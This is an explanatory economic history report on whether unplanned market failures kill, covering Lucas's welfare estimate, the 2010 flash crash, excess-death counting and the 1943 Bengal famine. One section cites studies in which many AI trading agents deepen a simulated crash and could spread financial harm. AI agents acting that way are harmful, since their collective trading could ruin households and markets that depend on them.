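# Market-driven famines and the post-Soviet mortality crisis: how deadly unplanned economic failures can be, and what that implies for AI agents

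## The claim that economic failures cost only output

An economic crisis is a sharp disruption of the production, trade or finance that a population depends on, such as a recession, bank failure, stock market crash or runaway inflation. Economists usually measure a crisis by lost output, meaning the goods and services the country would have produced without it. They express this loss as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Measured that way, a crisis looks recoverable, because factories reopen, people go back to work, and a few good years may bring production back to its earlier trend.

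The Bengal famine of 1943 and the surge in Russian mortality in the early 1990s together account for millions of deaths. In both, most of the people involved were doing ordinary things like buying, selling, hiring and laying off workers. Scholars disagree about how many of the deaths to attribute to that behaviour and how many to war, weather or government decisions. The more general dispute is whether a failure of decentralized economic behaviour, with nobody in charge and nobody meaning harm, can kill on a large scale or only destroys output that later growth restores.

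Hardly anyone explicitly defends the second answer, that economic failures cost only output. People usually assume it rather than argue for it, and the assumption shows mainly in what they choose to count. Still, one can build a respectable case for it from a famous calculation by the economist Robert Lucas, the databases that measure banking crises by lost GDP, and the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010. Lucas and the others whose work this case draws on do not claim that crises cannot kill.

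### Lucas's estimate

In *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Lucas asked what it would be worth to people to eliminate economic ups and downs. He imagined a single consumer who represents the whole United States. Her consumption grows along a steady trend, but good and bad years push it above or below that trend. Removing these swings while keeping the average the same would make her better off, because she dislikes risk. Lucas measured the gain as the fraction λ by which her consumption on the bumpy path would have to rise, in every year, to make that path as good to her as the smooth one.

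The answer needs two ingredients. One is the size of the swings: σ² is the variance of the logarithm of consumption around its trend. The other is her dislike of risk, γ, which enters through the standard assumption that consuming an amount c gives her a utility of c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log c when γ equals 1. If the swings follow a bell curve in logarithms, the algebra collapses to

λ ≈ ½γσ²

Lucas estimated σ at 0.032 for 1947 to 2001, meaning that consumption was about 3 percent off trend in a typical year. With γ = 1, this gives ½ × 0.032² ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05 percent of consumption. A person who spends $40,000 a year would pay $20 a year to eliminate the business cycle. At γ = 4, the top of the range Lucas considered usual, she would pay about $80. These amounts are small because the formula squares σ, and 0.032 squared is only about 0.001.

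Other policies look far more valuable by the same measure. Lucas put the gain from ending 10 percent inflation at 1 percent of income. According to *A Quantitative Defense of Stabilization Policy*, his original 1987 calculation valued raising annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point at nearly 50 times as much as removing every fluctuation. Lucas concluded that it was unrealistic to hope for gains above a tenth of a percent from better management of the business cycle.

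Many economists have disputed Lucas's figure. In a survey described in the University of Texas' *What would you pay to eliminate business cycles or inflation* (2025), respondents offered 5 to 6 percent of lifetime consumption, at least a hundred times his estimate. Barlevy (2001), in *The Cost of Business Cycles Under Endogenous Growth*, argued that fluctuations can slow growth itself, in which case later growth does not make up the loss. Lucas replied that the result, a gain of up to 7 percent, depends on a parameter about which there is little evidence. *Crash States*, another response to his lecture, considers rare states in which the economy collapses, a possibility missing from his list of refinements. The average also hides large differences between people. Lucas reported a model by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith in which the average gain is about 0.1 percent, but people who are both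 poor and unemployed gain the equivalent of a permanent 4 percent increase in consumption.

However, λ does not measure deaths, because the consumer in Lucas's basic calculation lives for ever, whatever happens to her consumption. That would be a serious omission in a study of famines, but Lucas was studying the postwar United States. His conclusion presupposes unemployment insurance at postwar American levels, and he remarked that estimates for the 1930s, before the modern welfare system, would be much higher. He argued that the ordinary ups and downs of a rich country with a safety net reduce its people's welfare only slightly, and he did not extend that argument to economic failure in general.

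### Banking crises scored by lost GDP

The standard record of banking crises also leaves out deaths, understandably. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, list 164 crises between 1970 and 2025. They estimate the output lost in each crisis by extending the GDP trend from up to twenty years before it, then adding up the shortfalls from that trend over four years, starting with the year the crisis began. The median loss is 31.75 percent of a year's GDP in high-income countries and 10.8 percent elsewhere, so by this measure a typical crisis was worse in a rich country. We don't know whether a ranking by deaths would give the same order, because the database records only dates, lost output, the cost to the treasury, emergency lending and bad loans.

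Laeven and Valencia's database of banking crises lists Russia twice, for 1998 with no figure for lost output, and for 2008 as a borderline case with a loss of zero. It omits the early 1990s, when Russians were dying in unusual numbers, because Laeven and Valencia record no systemic banking crisis there in those years. That omission is reasonable in a database of banking crises, but anyone who used it as a list of the worst economic failures would miss those years.

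Even for output, the word "restores" is too strong. Laeven and Valencia date the end of a crisis to the year before GDP and bank credit both start growing again for at least two years. By that rule, a crisis can be over while production is still well below its pre-crisis trend. *Financial Crises and Economic Activity* reports that systemic banking crises tend to have lasting negative effects on output.

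### The flash crash

The events of the afternoon of May 6, 2010 are probably the best single piece of evidence for the view that economic failures cost only output. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the account of the two US market regulators. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. High-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) and other intermediaries absorbed the first sales, but their capacity was limited, and together they never held more than 6,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, the standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. Across more than 300 securities,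 over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

At that same second the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08, 36 minutes after the episode began, the E-mini was nearly back to its starting price.

Nobody planned the crash. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes participants that acted correctly on the information available to them but amplified a shock that none of them caused alone. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern while prices fell. The crash was a large failure that resulted from many separate decisions, and it reversed before the market closed.

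How far one can generalize from the crash depends on why it reversed and what it affected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) credits human intervention for the reversal, but the regulators describe an automatic safeguard that the exchange had put in place beforehand. A share price can halve and recover within the hour without changing what the company makes, but a later fall in food prices does not undo the harm to a household that could not buy food for two months.

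### What would count as a deadly emergent failure

The flash crash is an example of what this report calls an emergent failure, a large harm that many parties cause by acting for their own reasons, without any of them planning it. An emergent failure refutes the output-only view only if it killed many people. A historical case must pass three tests.

- **Dispersed decisions.** Many parties made the choices that mattered, and no single one controlled the outcome.
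- **No intent to kill.** Traders may have wanted a higher price, or employers a smaller payroll, but nobody was aiming at the deaths.
- **Dependence on the economic failure.** The deaths would not have occurred without it.

A siege fails the intent condition because the harm is deliberate. A famine that follows one government's seizure of the harvest fails the dispersal condition, even if the officials expected no one to starve. Dependence on the economic failure is the hardest condition to establish, because crises tend to coincide with wars, epidemics and bad weather, which kill people on their own. The economic failure need not be the only cause. If a poor harvest would have killed ten thousand people and a panic in the grain market raised the toll to a hundred thousand, the additional ninety thousand deaths meet the condition. Few real cases will pass or fail completely, so for most of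 them it is more useful to estimate the share of deaths that pass.

### Counting the dead

In his 1995 lecture *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure*, Amartya Sen argued that there is good reason to treat mortality as a test of economic performance. He allowed that death is not an economic event, but argued that the influences that raise or lower death rates often have economic causes. Deaths from economic failure are hard to count because death certificates rarely list a price rise or a lost job. Demographers therefore count excess deaths, the deaths above the number expected had the crisis not happened. The result depends on the baseline they choose, which is the death rate they assume for the no-crisis case.

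In a hypothetical country of ten million people, 100,000 died in the last normal year before a three-year crisis. One demographer assumes that without the crisis, deaths would have stayed at 100,000 a year. Another points out that the population was ageing and deaths were already rising by 4,000 a year, so she projects that trend forward.

| Crisis year | Recorded deaths | Expected, last normal year | Excess | Expected, rising trend | Excess |
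|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 104,000 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 130,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 108,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 115,000 | 100,000 | 15,000 | 112,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 365,000 | 300,000 | 65,000 | 324,000 | 41,000 |

Both demographers accept all the recorded deaths, but their estimates of the toll differ by 24,000. Carrying the pre-crisis trend forward lowered the toll here, but would have raised it if deaths had been falling before the crisis. Estimates of lost output have the same weakness. Laeven and Valencia concede that the size of their estimated losses is sensitive to how they calculate the trend.

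Neither total gives the cause of the deaths. If influenza struck in the second year, both totals include its victims. Attributing excess deaths to the economic failure therefore requires separate evidence.

### What "recoverable" can mean

Much of the appeal of the output-only view comes from the word "recoverable", which covers three different things.

The flash crash and most recessions are recoverable in the sense that output can return, though growth may resume without production ever returning to its earlier trend.

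Death rates can return to their earlier level after a crisis. Suppose the invented country again records 100,000 deaths in its fourth year. Its mortality crisis is over, and a chart of the death rate shows a temporary rise with a level stretch on either side.

Later growth does not bring back the 65,000, or 41,000, people who died. Output figures can even make the crisis look less severe than it was. If those who died produced less than the average, as the very old and the destitute often do, their deaths raise output per head.

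An economy's output and death rates can both recover, but the recovery doesn't show how many people died before it. Defenders of the output-only view could reply that too few people die in economic crises for the deaths to matter next to the lost production. That is a reasonable belief about the postwar recessions Lucas studied, but it is an empirical claim, and it is most likely to be false for Bengal and Russia.

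### Why the dispute matters for AI agents

Researchers now ask the same question about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and take actions such as buying, selling or sending messages. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee argue that once many interacting agents run on the same underlying model, the main worry is the risk from the whole population rather than the faults of any one agent. Most of the precedents come from finance. In a market simulated for *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 400 AI traders whose model sells when prices fall deepened a crash the size of the 2010 flash crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that a flash crash among agents could spill over into the real economy and cause "widespread financial harm". *Underwriting the Agent Economy*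 (2026), which takes an insurer's perspective, observes that anomalies among interacting agents have so far been brief and have not caused catastrophic losses.

If past economic crises are to set an upper bound on the harm that agents could do by accident, meaning a level that an argument shows will not be exceeded, the deadly crises have to be included. Each one that passes the three tests raises the bound. The precedents above make it easy to treat the worst financial crash on record as roughly the upper bound, but that would measure the harm only in money.

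## Bengal 1943: how food prices outran wages

In 1943 Bengal was a province of British India with about 60 million people, most of them in villages. It is now divided between the Indian state of West Bengal and Bangladesh. Rice supplied four-fifths of the calories people ate, according to *The Ripple that Drowns?* (Ó Gráda, 2007). A grown man ate about 8 pounds of it a week, which gave him at most 2,000 calories a day. People who lived on so little could hardly eat less when rice became more expensive. Between December 1941 and August 1943 its wholesale price in Calcutta rose fivefold, while farm labourers' wages rose far less. The famine that followed probably killed about two million people.

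Wholesalers quoted rice prices in rupees (Rs.) per maund, about 82 pounds. Shops sold rice by the seer, a fortieth of a maund or a little over 2 pounds. A man usually ate about 4 seers a week.

### Three phases

Most later work on the famine responds to Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, which divides it into three phases.

The first phase ran from the beginning of 1942 to March 1943. Rice had cost about as much in 1941 as in 1914, and wages and customary charges had settled around that stable price. Then Japan occupied Burma, which ended Burmese rice imports, and the war brought army camps, airfields and factory orders to Bengal. The government paid for much of this with newly printed money. The price of rice in Calcutta rose from about Rs. 7 a maund in December 1941 to Rs. 13–14 a year later. Few people had starved by then, but in February 1943 district officials were already reporting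 villagers going without food.

Starvation was at its worst during the second phase, from March to November 1943. The price of rice in Calcutta reached Rs. 21 on 12 March, passed Rs. 30 by 21 May and stood at Rs. 37 on 20 August. From September, the official quotations are useless because of a legal maximum price. Unofficial reports from the eastern districts put rice at Rs. 80 in Chittagong in October and Rs. 105 in Dacca. Historians still argue over how much a poor winter harvest, people holding rice back and government buying each contributed to this second jump.

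The third phase began in November 1943 and lasted through most of 1944. A very large harvest came in, rice became cheaper, and acute starvation eased. But the death rate peaked in December 1943 because epidemics were now spreading.

### The entitlement approach

High prices alone do not explain who goes hungry. If every income in Bengal had risen as fast as the price of rice, nobody would have lost the ability to buy it. Sen therefore asked what each person could legally obtain, and built his account from three ideas.

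A person's endowment is what they own and can use to get food. A peasant has land, tools and the ability to work, and a landless labourer has little besides the last of these. The exchange entitlement mapping is the relation that converts an endowment into all the different bundles of goods its owner could obtain, by producing things, trading them or claiming a benefit from the state. Those bundles together make up the person's entitlement. If none of them contains enough food to live on, the person has suffered an entitlement failure. Sen calls the endowments that lead to this result the starvation set. With x for an endowment and E(x) for the bundles it can yield,

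S = {x : no bundle in E(x) contains enough food}

A person can fall into the starvation set by losing part of what he owns, as when a farmer sells his field. He can also fall into it without losing anything, because the set grows when food prices rise relative to the price of what people have to sell. It can then include a labourer who is as strong and as willing to work as he was the year before.

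For someone who lives by selling one thing, Sen reduces this to a formula. Let q be the quantity they can sell, p(own) its price and p(food) the price of food. The most food they can obtain is

F = q × p(own) / p(food)

For a barber, q is the number of haircuts customers will pay for. For a labourer, q is days of work and p(own) is the daily wage. The fraction is the rate at which people exchange what they sell for food. For a grower who eats his own rice, the fraction is always 1 because his product and his food are the same thing, so his F can fall only if he harvests less.

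Sen calls the grower's kind of loss a direct entitlement failure. In a trade entitlement failure, people who sell something else to buy food can no longer get enough of it, either because what they sell buys less food or because they have less to sell. The difference also matters for people who farm someone else's land. A sharecropper receives a share of the crop, so he gets his rice directly. A hired labourer may live no worse in normal years, but he is paid in money and has to buy his food at the market price.

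Osmani (1993), in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, sorts entitlement failures by four sources. A fisherman who lives on rice could suffer any of them. He may lose his boat, which is a loss of endowment. He may keep the boat but catch too little, which is a production failure. His catch may be normal but the price of fish may fall relative to rice, which is an exchange failure. Or a state benefit he was counting on may stop, which Osmani calls a transfer failure. Charity does not count as a transfer here because nobody has a legal claim to it.

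As Osmani stresses, every entitlement failure has one of these sources by definition, so the approach doesn't explain a famine until someone shows which of them caused it. He also points out that the wording has changed. In *Starvation and Exchange Entitlements* (Sen 1977), the first long application to Bengal, a failure of "exchange entitlement" excluded peasants whose own crops failed and people who lost their assets. The 1981 version includes both. Sen claims that most victims in Bengal starved through exchange, because what they sold no longer bought enough rice.

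He admits that the approach has several limits. Property rights can be vague, especially outside a modern market economy, so it may be unclear what a person is entitled to. The approach leaves out looting and other unlawful transfers. It also leaves out people who eat less than they could, whether from habit, ignorance or apathy, or because they would rather go hungry than sell the tools they need next year. Finally, it covers starvation, but epidemics cause many famine deaths, sometimes most of them.

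The second limit mattered little in Bengal. People looted some rice early in 1943, but Sen observes that others died in front of well-stocked food shops protected by the state. They had no legal claim to the rice inside. A famine can therefore happen without anyone breaking the law or wishing the victims harm.

### What a day's work bought

The best wage figures come from Birbhum, a district in western Bengal. Sen took the daily pay of unskilled men from the log books of a farm and a dairy at Sriniketan and compared it with retail rice prices recorded nearby.

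In December 1941 a man earned Rs. 0.37 a day and rice cost Rs. 0.14 a seer, so a day's work bought 0.37 / 0.14 ≈ 2.6 seers. By May 1943 his daily wage had risen by about a third, to Rs. 0.50, but rice cost Rs. 0.78 a seer, so a day's work bought 0.50 / 0.78 ≈ 0.64 seer. The labour-rice exchange rate, the amount of rice that a day's wage buys, had fallen to 24 on an index where December 1941 is 100.

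| Month | Daily wage (Rs.) | Rice (Rs. per seer) | Labour-rice exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 100 |
| September 1942 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88 |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 38 |
| February 1943 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 75 |
| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 24 |
| August 1943 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 79 |

Ó Gráda puts a grown man's usual ration at 4 seers of rice a week. In December 1941, six days' work bought nearly 16 seers, about enough for four men. In May 1943 it bought less than 4. A labourer who found work six days a week and spent all his wages on rice could not quite buy his own usual ration, and had nothing left for his wife and children.

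Few labourers can have had even that much. They earned most of their year's money at planting and at the main harvest, and had to make it last. Harvest wages in December 1942 were Rs. 0.44 a day, enough for about 1.8 seers of rice, but a rupee saved until May bought only a third as much rice as it had in December. Nobody who agreed on a wage in December knew that the price was about to triple. The exchange rate also leaves out days without work. A cyclone, floods and a crop disease had damaged the winter harvest of 1942, so there was less to cut, and the money wage fell that November, when it normally rose. Sen suspects that employment fell too, but there are no solid figures.

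Data from two employers in one district is weak evidence about 60 million people. Province-wide figures show the same pattern, though they are cruder because they pair wages and prices from different twelve-month periods. According to the official indices, farm wages rose by 25 percent between 1939–40 and 1942–43 and the price of food grains nearly quadrupled, so a day's pay bought about a third as much grain as before.

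### Fish, milk and haircuts

Many villagers lived by selling something other than their labour, and the amount of rice they could buy often fell just as steeply. In Bolpur, a market town in Birbhum, a given quantity of fish bought only 27% as much rice in May 1943 as in December 1941. The figure was 21% for milk and 18% for a haircut. Cloth, mustard oil and bamboo umbrellas lost about half their value in rice, or a little more. Wheat flour, which people can eat instead of rice, lost the least, keeping 72% of its value.

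The haircut is the clearest case. Its index moves in exact inverse proportion to the price of rice, which means that the barber charged the same in December 1943 as two years earlier. His customers may have thought this price perfectly fair. In the formula, p(own) stayed the same while p(food) rose more than fivefold, so F fell by four-fifths even if he cut as much hair as ever.

The barber probably gave fewer haircuts, too. A labourer whose wage buys only a quarter as much rice as before cuts his other spending first. He lets his hair grow and stops buying fish and milk, which most Bengalis regarded as luxuries. The barber and the fisherman then sell less, and the money from each sale buys less rice, so they stop buying from the weaver and the potter. Each household is only trying to protect its own supply of rice, but its cutbacks reduce other households' income. Sen argues that this fall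 in demand pushed more groups into destitution during the second phase, as it had in other famines, including one in seventeenth-century France.

The evidence for this step is weaker than for the rest. The Bolpur records give prices but not the number of haircuts or the weight of fish sold, so the drop in sales is inferred. The evidence on fish is also harder to interpret because the army had the larger boats removed from the river districts in May 1942 to keep them from a Japanese invasion force. This reduced catches as well as transport. Scarcer fish should have sold for more, and the price did recover for a while that summer, but fishermen without boats gained nothing from it. Prices in the Calcutta market suggest a milder fall, with fish still worth about half as much rice in May 1943 as before.

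### Who became destitute

If what people had to sell determined who starved, those who sold labour, fish or services should have suffered more than those who grew rice. P. C. Mahalanobis, R. Mukherjea and A. Ghosh collected the main evidence on this in a survey for the Indian Statistical Institute in 1944 and 1945. They chose 41 of the province's 86 subdivisions according to how badly the famine had hit them, then picked villages within these at random. They surveyed a fifth of the families in each of 386 villages, nearly 16,000 families in all, and recorded how each family had made its living in January 1939, January 1943 and May 1944.

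Sen used their figures to calculate the percentage of families in each occupation who became destitute.

| Occupation at start of period | January 1939 to January 1943 | January 1943 to May 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Transport | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Husking rice | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Agricultural labour | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Crafts | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Trade | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Part peasant, part labourer | 0.9 | 1.4 |
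| Peasant farming and sharecropping | 0.7 | 1.3 |

During the famine, fishing families became destitute at seven times the rate of peasants and sharecroppers, and farm labourers at three and a half times. Labourers were by far the largest group in absolute numbers. Husking rice by hand was badly paid, and almost all the huskers were women, many of whom took up the work after losing a husband or another earner. The number of families living on it grew by two-thirds between 1939 and 1944, so moving into it was a sign of distress.

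The ranking matches what Sen's account predicts, with two reservations. First, much the same occupations had been sinking fastest before 1943, so part of the pattern reflects ordinary poverty. The biggest change was in speed. The first column covers four years and the second only sixteen months, and on a monthly basis labourers fell into destitution about eight times as fast as before, and fishing families about eighteen times as fast. Second, craftsmen's rate of destitution sped up less than peasants' did, but it should have sped up more if exchange rates explained the whole pattern.

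These percentages are probably too low, because a survey of families still present in 1944 misses those who had died out or left for good. A smaller study by K. Mukerji, of five villages in the eastern district of Faridpur, did count them. Among farm labourers, 52 percent of families became destitute in 1943, and 40 percent disappeared altogether. For peasants and sharecroppers, the figures were 18 and 6 percent.

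So growing rice only partly protected a family. Many small farmers sold too much of their crop after the harvest, when the price already looked very good, and had to buy rice back at a much higher one. Ó Gráda puts more weight on their losses than Sen does. In the Mahalanobis survey, about 400,000 families who lived wholly or partly by farming, roughly 8 percent of such families, ended up in a worse occupation between January 1943 and May 1944. Another researcher interviewed destitute migrants in Calcutta in September 1943 and found that more than one in five had farmed as owners or tenants. Ó Gráda takes this as a sign that the rice crop itself had fallen short, since growers with rice to sell should do fairly well when prices are high. Both accounts agree that labourers were hit hardest.

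### Why Calcutta's workers kept eating

Calcutta's factories, docks and railways supplied the war against Japan, and the provincial government treated feeding their workers as a wartime obligation. In August 1942, months before the worst price rises, the Bengal Chamber of Commerce set up a scheme, with official help, to guarantee basic foods to its member firms' grain shops. By December it covered 620,000 employees. Other chambers' schemes covered 170,000, and arrangements for government, railway, port and city staff covered another 300,000. More than a million workers and their dependants could count on affordable food. The government also supplied shops that sold to the general public, and in July 1943 it opened one that sold subsidized rice to the very poor, according to History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*.

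In Sen's terms, these employees had a better entitlement even though they owned no more than before. Their jobs gave them the right to buy cheap rice, so the price they paid for food stayed low while it soared for everyone else. A farm labourer might have been as strong as a docker, but he couldn't buy rice at that price because his employer didn't belong to a scheme.

After attempts to buy rice for Calcutta at fixed prices had failed, the government went back in March 1943 to buying it in the districts at whatever the market price was, and prices there rose very sharply. War workers and soldiers were also spending their new wages on food. Sen concludes that people outside the protected groups had to bear the result. The famine is therefore hard to classify under the test of dispersed decisions, because prices resulted from many separate purchases, but officials and employers had decided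 in advance which people would not have to pay them.

Most of the starving people in Calcutta had come from the villages. They filled the streets by July, and by October at least 100,000 of them were sick or starving. Charities ran kitchens, and from August the government took responsibility for relief. All kitchens served at the same hour so that nobody could eat twice. Relief organizations removed 3,363 bodies from the city in October alone. At the end of that month the government passed an ordinance to move the destitute out of the city. Calcutta's regular residents largely escaped starvation, but they did not escape the epidemics of the following years.

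### How many died

In October 1943 the governor of Bengal told London that at least 2,000 people were dying each week. The official Famine Inquiry Commission's later figure for 1943 implies about 38,000 a week in the second half of that year. Deaths were hard to count largely because of how the province recorded them. Each village relied on a watchman, usually illiterate, who earned Rs. 6 or 7 a month, which by May 1943 bought about two weeks' rice for one man. Some watchmen left for better-paid work on military sites and some died, and deaths in their villages went unrecorded for weeks or months. Nobody registered the people who died on the roads.

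All the main estimates of excess deaths start from the death registers and add a correction for unregistered deaths. They differ in the period they cover, the baseline they use and the size of the correction.

| Estimate | Deaths counted | Baseline | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine Inquiry Commission | All Bengal, January 1943 to June 1944 | Average of the previous five years | 1.5 million |
| Sen | West Bengal, 1943 to 1946, multiplied by three | 1941–42 average, or 1942 alone | 2.7 to 3.0 million |
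| Sen's method on fuller data | All Bengal, 1943 to 1945 | 1941–42 average, or 1942 alone | 1.8 to 1.9 million |
| Dyson and Maharatna | All Bengal | Falling trend from before the famine | 2.1 million |

The commission found about 689,000 excess registered deaths in 1943 and raised this to one million to account for unregistered deaths. It then added 422,000 for the first half of 1944, which it did not adjust because it believed registration had improved. It rounded the total up to 1.5 million. W. R. Aykroyd, the member who made the calculation, later called the total an underestimate.

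Sen thought that the commission had stopped counting too early and corrected too little for unregistered deaths. In a census report on West Bengal, he found that registered deaths stayed above normal until the end of the decade, though he counted the excess only up to 1946. He raised it by 51 percent to account for unregistered deaths. West Bengal had held a third of the old province's people and had about a third of its deaths, so he multiplied by three to estimate the total for the whole province. This gave between 2.7 and 3.05 million deaths, and because several of his assumptions tended to make the estimate too low, he settled on about 3 million.

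Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna later found registration figures for the whole undivided province, which other scholars had overlooked. Maharatna (1992), in *The Demography of Indian Famines*, gives two reasons why Sen's total is too high. Sen's West Bengal figures show a sharp drop in deaths in 1942 that did not occur in the whole province, which made the normal level of deaths look too low. They also show deaths staying high for years, whereas in the full figures the excess had ended by mid-1945. Applying Sen's method to the full figures gives 1.8 to 1.9 million deaths. Dyson, in *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia*, adds that the death rate had been falling before the famine, and that carrying this trend forward raises the estimate to 2.1 million.

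This last figure is the best supported because it covers the whole province and allows for the trend. The true number may still be somewhat higher, because the correction for unregistered deaths uses West Bengal's average for the 1940s, and registration was probably worse than average in 1943.

### What people died of

It is unclear from the registers how many of the dead starved, because officials rarely used starvation as a heading and entered such deaths under fever, dysentery or diarrhoea. Starvation seems to have peaked in September and October 1943, followed by cholera in October and November, malaria in December and smallpox the next spring. By December 1943, a day's wage in Birbhum had recovered to 79 percent of its old value in rice. Deaths across the province still peaked that month, since cheaper rice was not enough for people who were already weak, homeless or infected.

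These deaths count towards an economic failure only if the epidemics would not have happened without it. Malaria killed many Bengalis every winter, and a bad season could have come anyway, but the commission found no malaria epidemic as severe in the province's recent history. Hunger could also plausibly have contributed to the epidemics. Starving people had left home in large numbers, crowded into places without clean water and carried infections with them, and they had no money for treatment. Maharatna also reports a suggestion that feeding contributed, since latent malaria can flare up when a starving person begins to eat again. Relief kitchens opened on a large scale in September 1943, and the malaria deaths followed that winter. This evidence doesn't establish the exact share of deaths caused by the economic failure, but it makes it likely that most of the two million would have lived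 if they had been able to buy rice in the spring and summer of 1943.

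## Bengal 1943: the harvest, the traders and the government

The labourers and fishermen of Bengal starved because rice had become too expensive for them. Whether the famine was an emergent failure depends largely on why the price rose. If the cause was a disastrous harvest, the famine was mainly a natural calamity that the authorities failed to relieve. If the cause was hoarding, the famine resulted from many thousands of private decisions. If the cause was government policy, a small number of officials were responsible. The Famine Inquiry Commission's *Report on Bengal* remarks that earlier famine commissions in India had a comparatively simple task, because drought had caused the famines they investigated.

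### How much rice there was

The winter rice crop, which Bengal's farmers cut in November and December, supplied nearly three-quarters of the province's rice. The cyclone, floods and crop disease of late 1942 left that crop 17 percent smaller than the average of the previous four years. Imports from Burma had also stopped, and the commission concluded that the primary cause of the famine was a serious shortage of rice. Explaining a famine by a fall in the total food supply per person is called food availability decline.

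Sen tested it by adding up the rice that became available in each calendar year: the winter crop cut the previous December, that year's spring and autumn crops, and net imports. The total for 1943 was about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, but 13 percent above the total for 1941, when there was no famine.

He then made several corrections, choosing assumptions that favoured the explanation he was rejecting. He used the commission's revised production figures, added wheat, and assumed that the population had grown by 1 percent a year, which he thought too high. Much of the food imported in 1943 arrived in the last three months, after starvation had peaked, so he subtracted the extra amount from the 1943 figure but made no deduction for 1941.

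| What Sen counted | 1943 compared with 1941 |
|---|---|
| Rice | 13 percent higher |
| Rice and wheat | 11 percent higher |
| Rice and wheat per head | 9 percent higher |
| The same, without the extra imports of late 1943 | 7 percent higher |

These totals exclude rice left over from earlier years. The commission believed that Bengal began 1943 with only about six weeks' supply of old rice, far less than in 1941. This could matter a good deal, because a year with more new rice can still have less rice in total. Suppose a province eats 9 million tons a year and starts with 2 million tons in store. If it gets 8 million tons of new rice in the first year and 9 million in the second, it ends both years with 1 million in store. If the third year brings 8.5 million, the new supply is 6 percent higher than in the first year, but people have only 9.5 million tons to draw on instead of 10 million.

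Sen answered that the year in between, 1942, had been unusually good. The average supply for 1942 and 1943 was the highest for any two successive years in his series. He also noted that the commission had no data on stocks. One of its members thought that any real surplus had disappeared years earlier. The good supply of 1942 makes empty stores in January 1943 less likely, but nobody had measured the stocks.

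The harvest figures are also in dispute. Sen and the historian Mark Tauger argued about them in letters to the *New York Review of Books* in 2011. Tauger objected that Sen's data came mainly from crop forecasts. Sen replied that he had used the commission's corrected series. Tauger answered that the commission had corrected only the area under the winter crop and had kept the forecast yield per acre. Sen maintained that the corrections took account of the storm damage, and that a separate study by George Blyn also found higher yields in 1942–43 than two years earlier.

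The objection is serious because, by Sen's own description, officials assumed a "normal" yield per acre and then judged what proportion of it the year's crop had reached. The commission raised the estimated area for every year in the series, but that does little to correct a misjudged yield in one of them. Such figures are probably too imprecise to establish a difference of 7 or 13 percent between two years.

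Bowbrick (2022), in *Entitlement and food availability decline (FAD)*, goes much further and accuses Sen of fraud. The useful part of his polemic is the argument that missing a food shortage is worse than imagining one. A government that imports food it doesn't need bears a manageable expense, but if it wrongly believes there is enough, people starve, because buying and shipping grain takes months. Bowbrick argues that the officials of 1943 believed there was enough rice, as Sen later did, and that if they had believed in a large shortage, they would have imported a million tons and prevented the famine. Sen thinks the officials were roughly right about the supply but wrong to infer that there could be no famine. He also holds that ending a famine takes a large public stock of food, whatever caused the famine, so the two largely agree on imports.

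Tauger's main evidence for a large shortage is the crop disease, a fungal infection called brown spot. He cites the plant pathologist S. Y. Padmanabhan, who published yields from two rice research stations hundreds of miles apart. None of the fifteen winter varieties grown there could resist the disease, and yields often fell to a tenth of the previous year's. Padmanabhan also presented evidence that the weather had favoured the fungus all over Bengal. Sen objected that two stations, in two of Bengal's 27 districts, are not enough to estimate the province's total harvest.

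Ó Gráda (2010), in *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, places the worst crop damage in the west, but nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 occurred in the east. Across 24 districts, he found that the fall in farm output explained little of the rise in the death rate. Population density and literacy among the young explained more. This fits Sen's view that local food production did not determine who starved, but it does not rule out a serious crop failure. The eastern districts normally relied on surplus rice from elsewhere, so a bad harvest in the west could still have left them short.

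*Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* (Mishra et al., 2019) used reconstructed soil moisture to rule out drought as a cause of the 1943 famine. It linked the period's five other major famines to drought. Western Bengal was unusually wet in the autumn of 1942. Vimal Mishra told the press that the Bengal famine was "completely because of policy failure", according to his institute, IIT Gandhinagar (2019). The soil data cannot support a claim that strong, because they don't show whether a cyclone or fungus destroyed crops, and they don't measure prices or policy.

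Scholars still disagree about the food supply. *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* reports that later work has largely affirmed Sen's position, while Paul (2024), in *1930-1943*, calls the debate unresolved. Ó Gráda concludes that there was a shortage but that its size cannot be settled. In February 1943 a Bengal minister estimated that the province produced 6.9 million tons of rice and needed 9.3 million. A leading merchant and politician later put the gap at only a million tons. Even Sen's figures show a shortfall of 5 percent from the five-year average, in a province where a normal harvest was barely enough.

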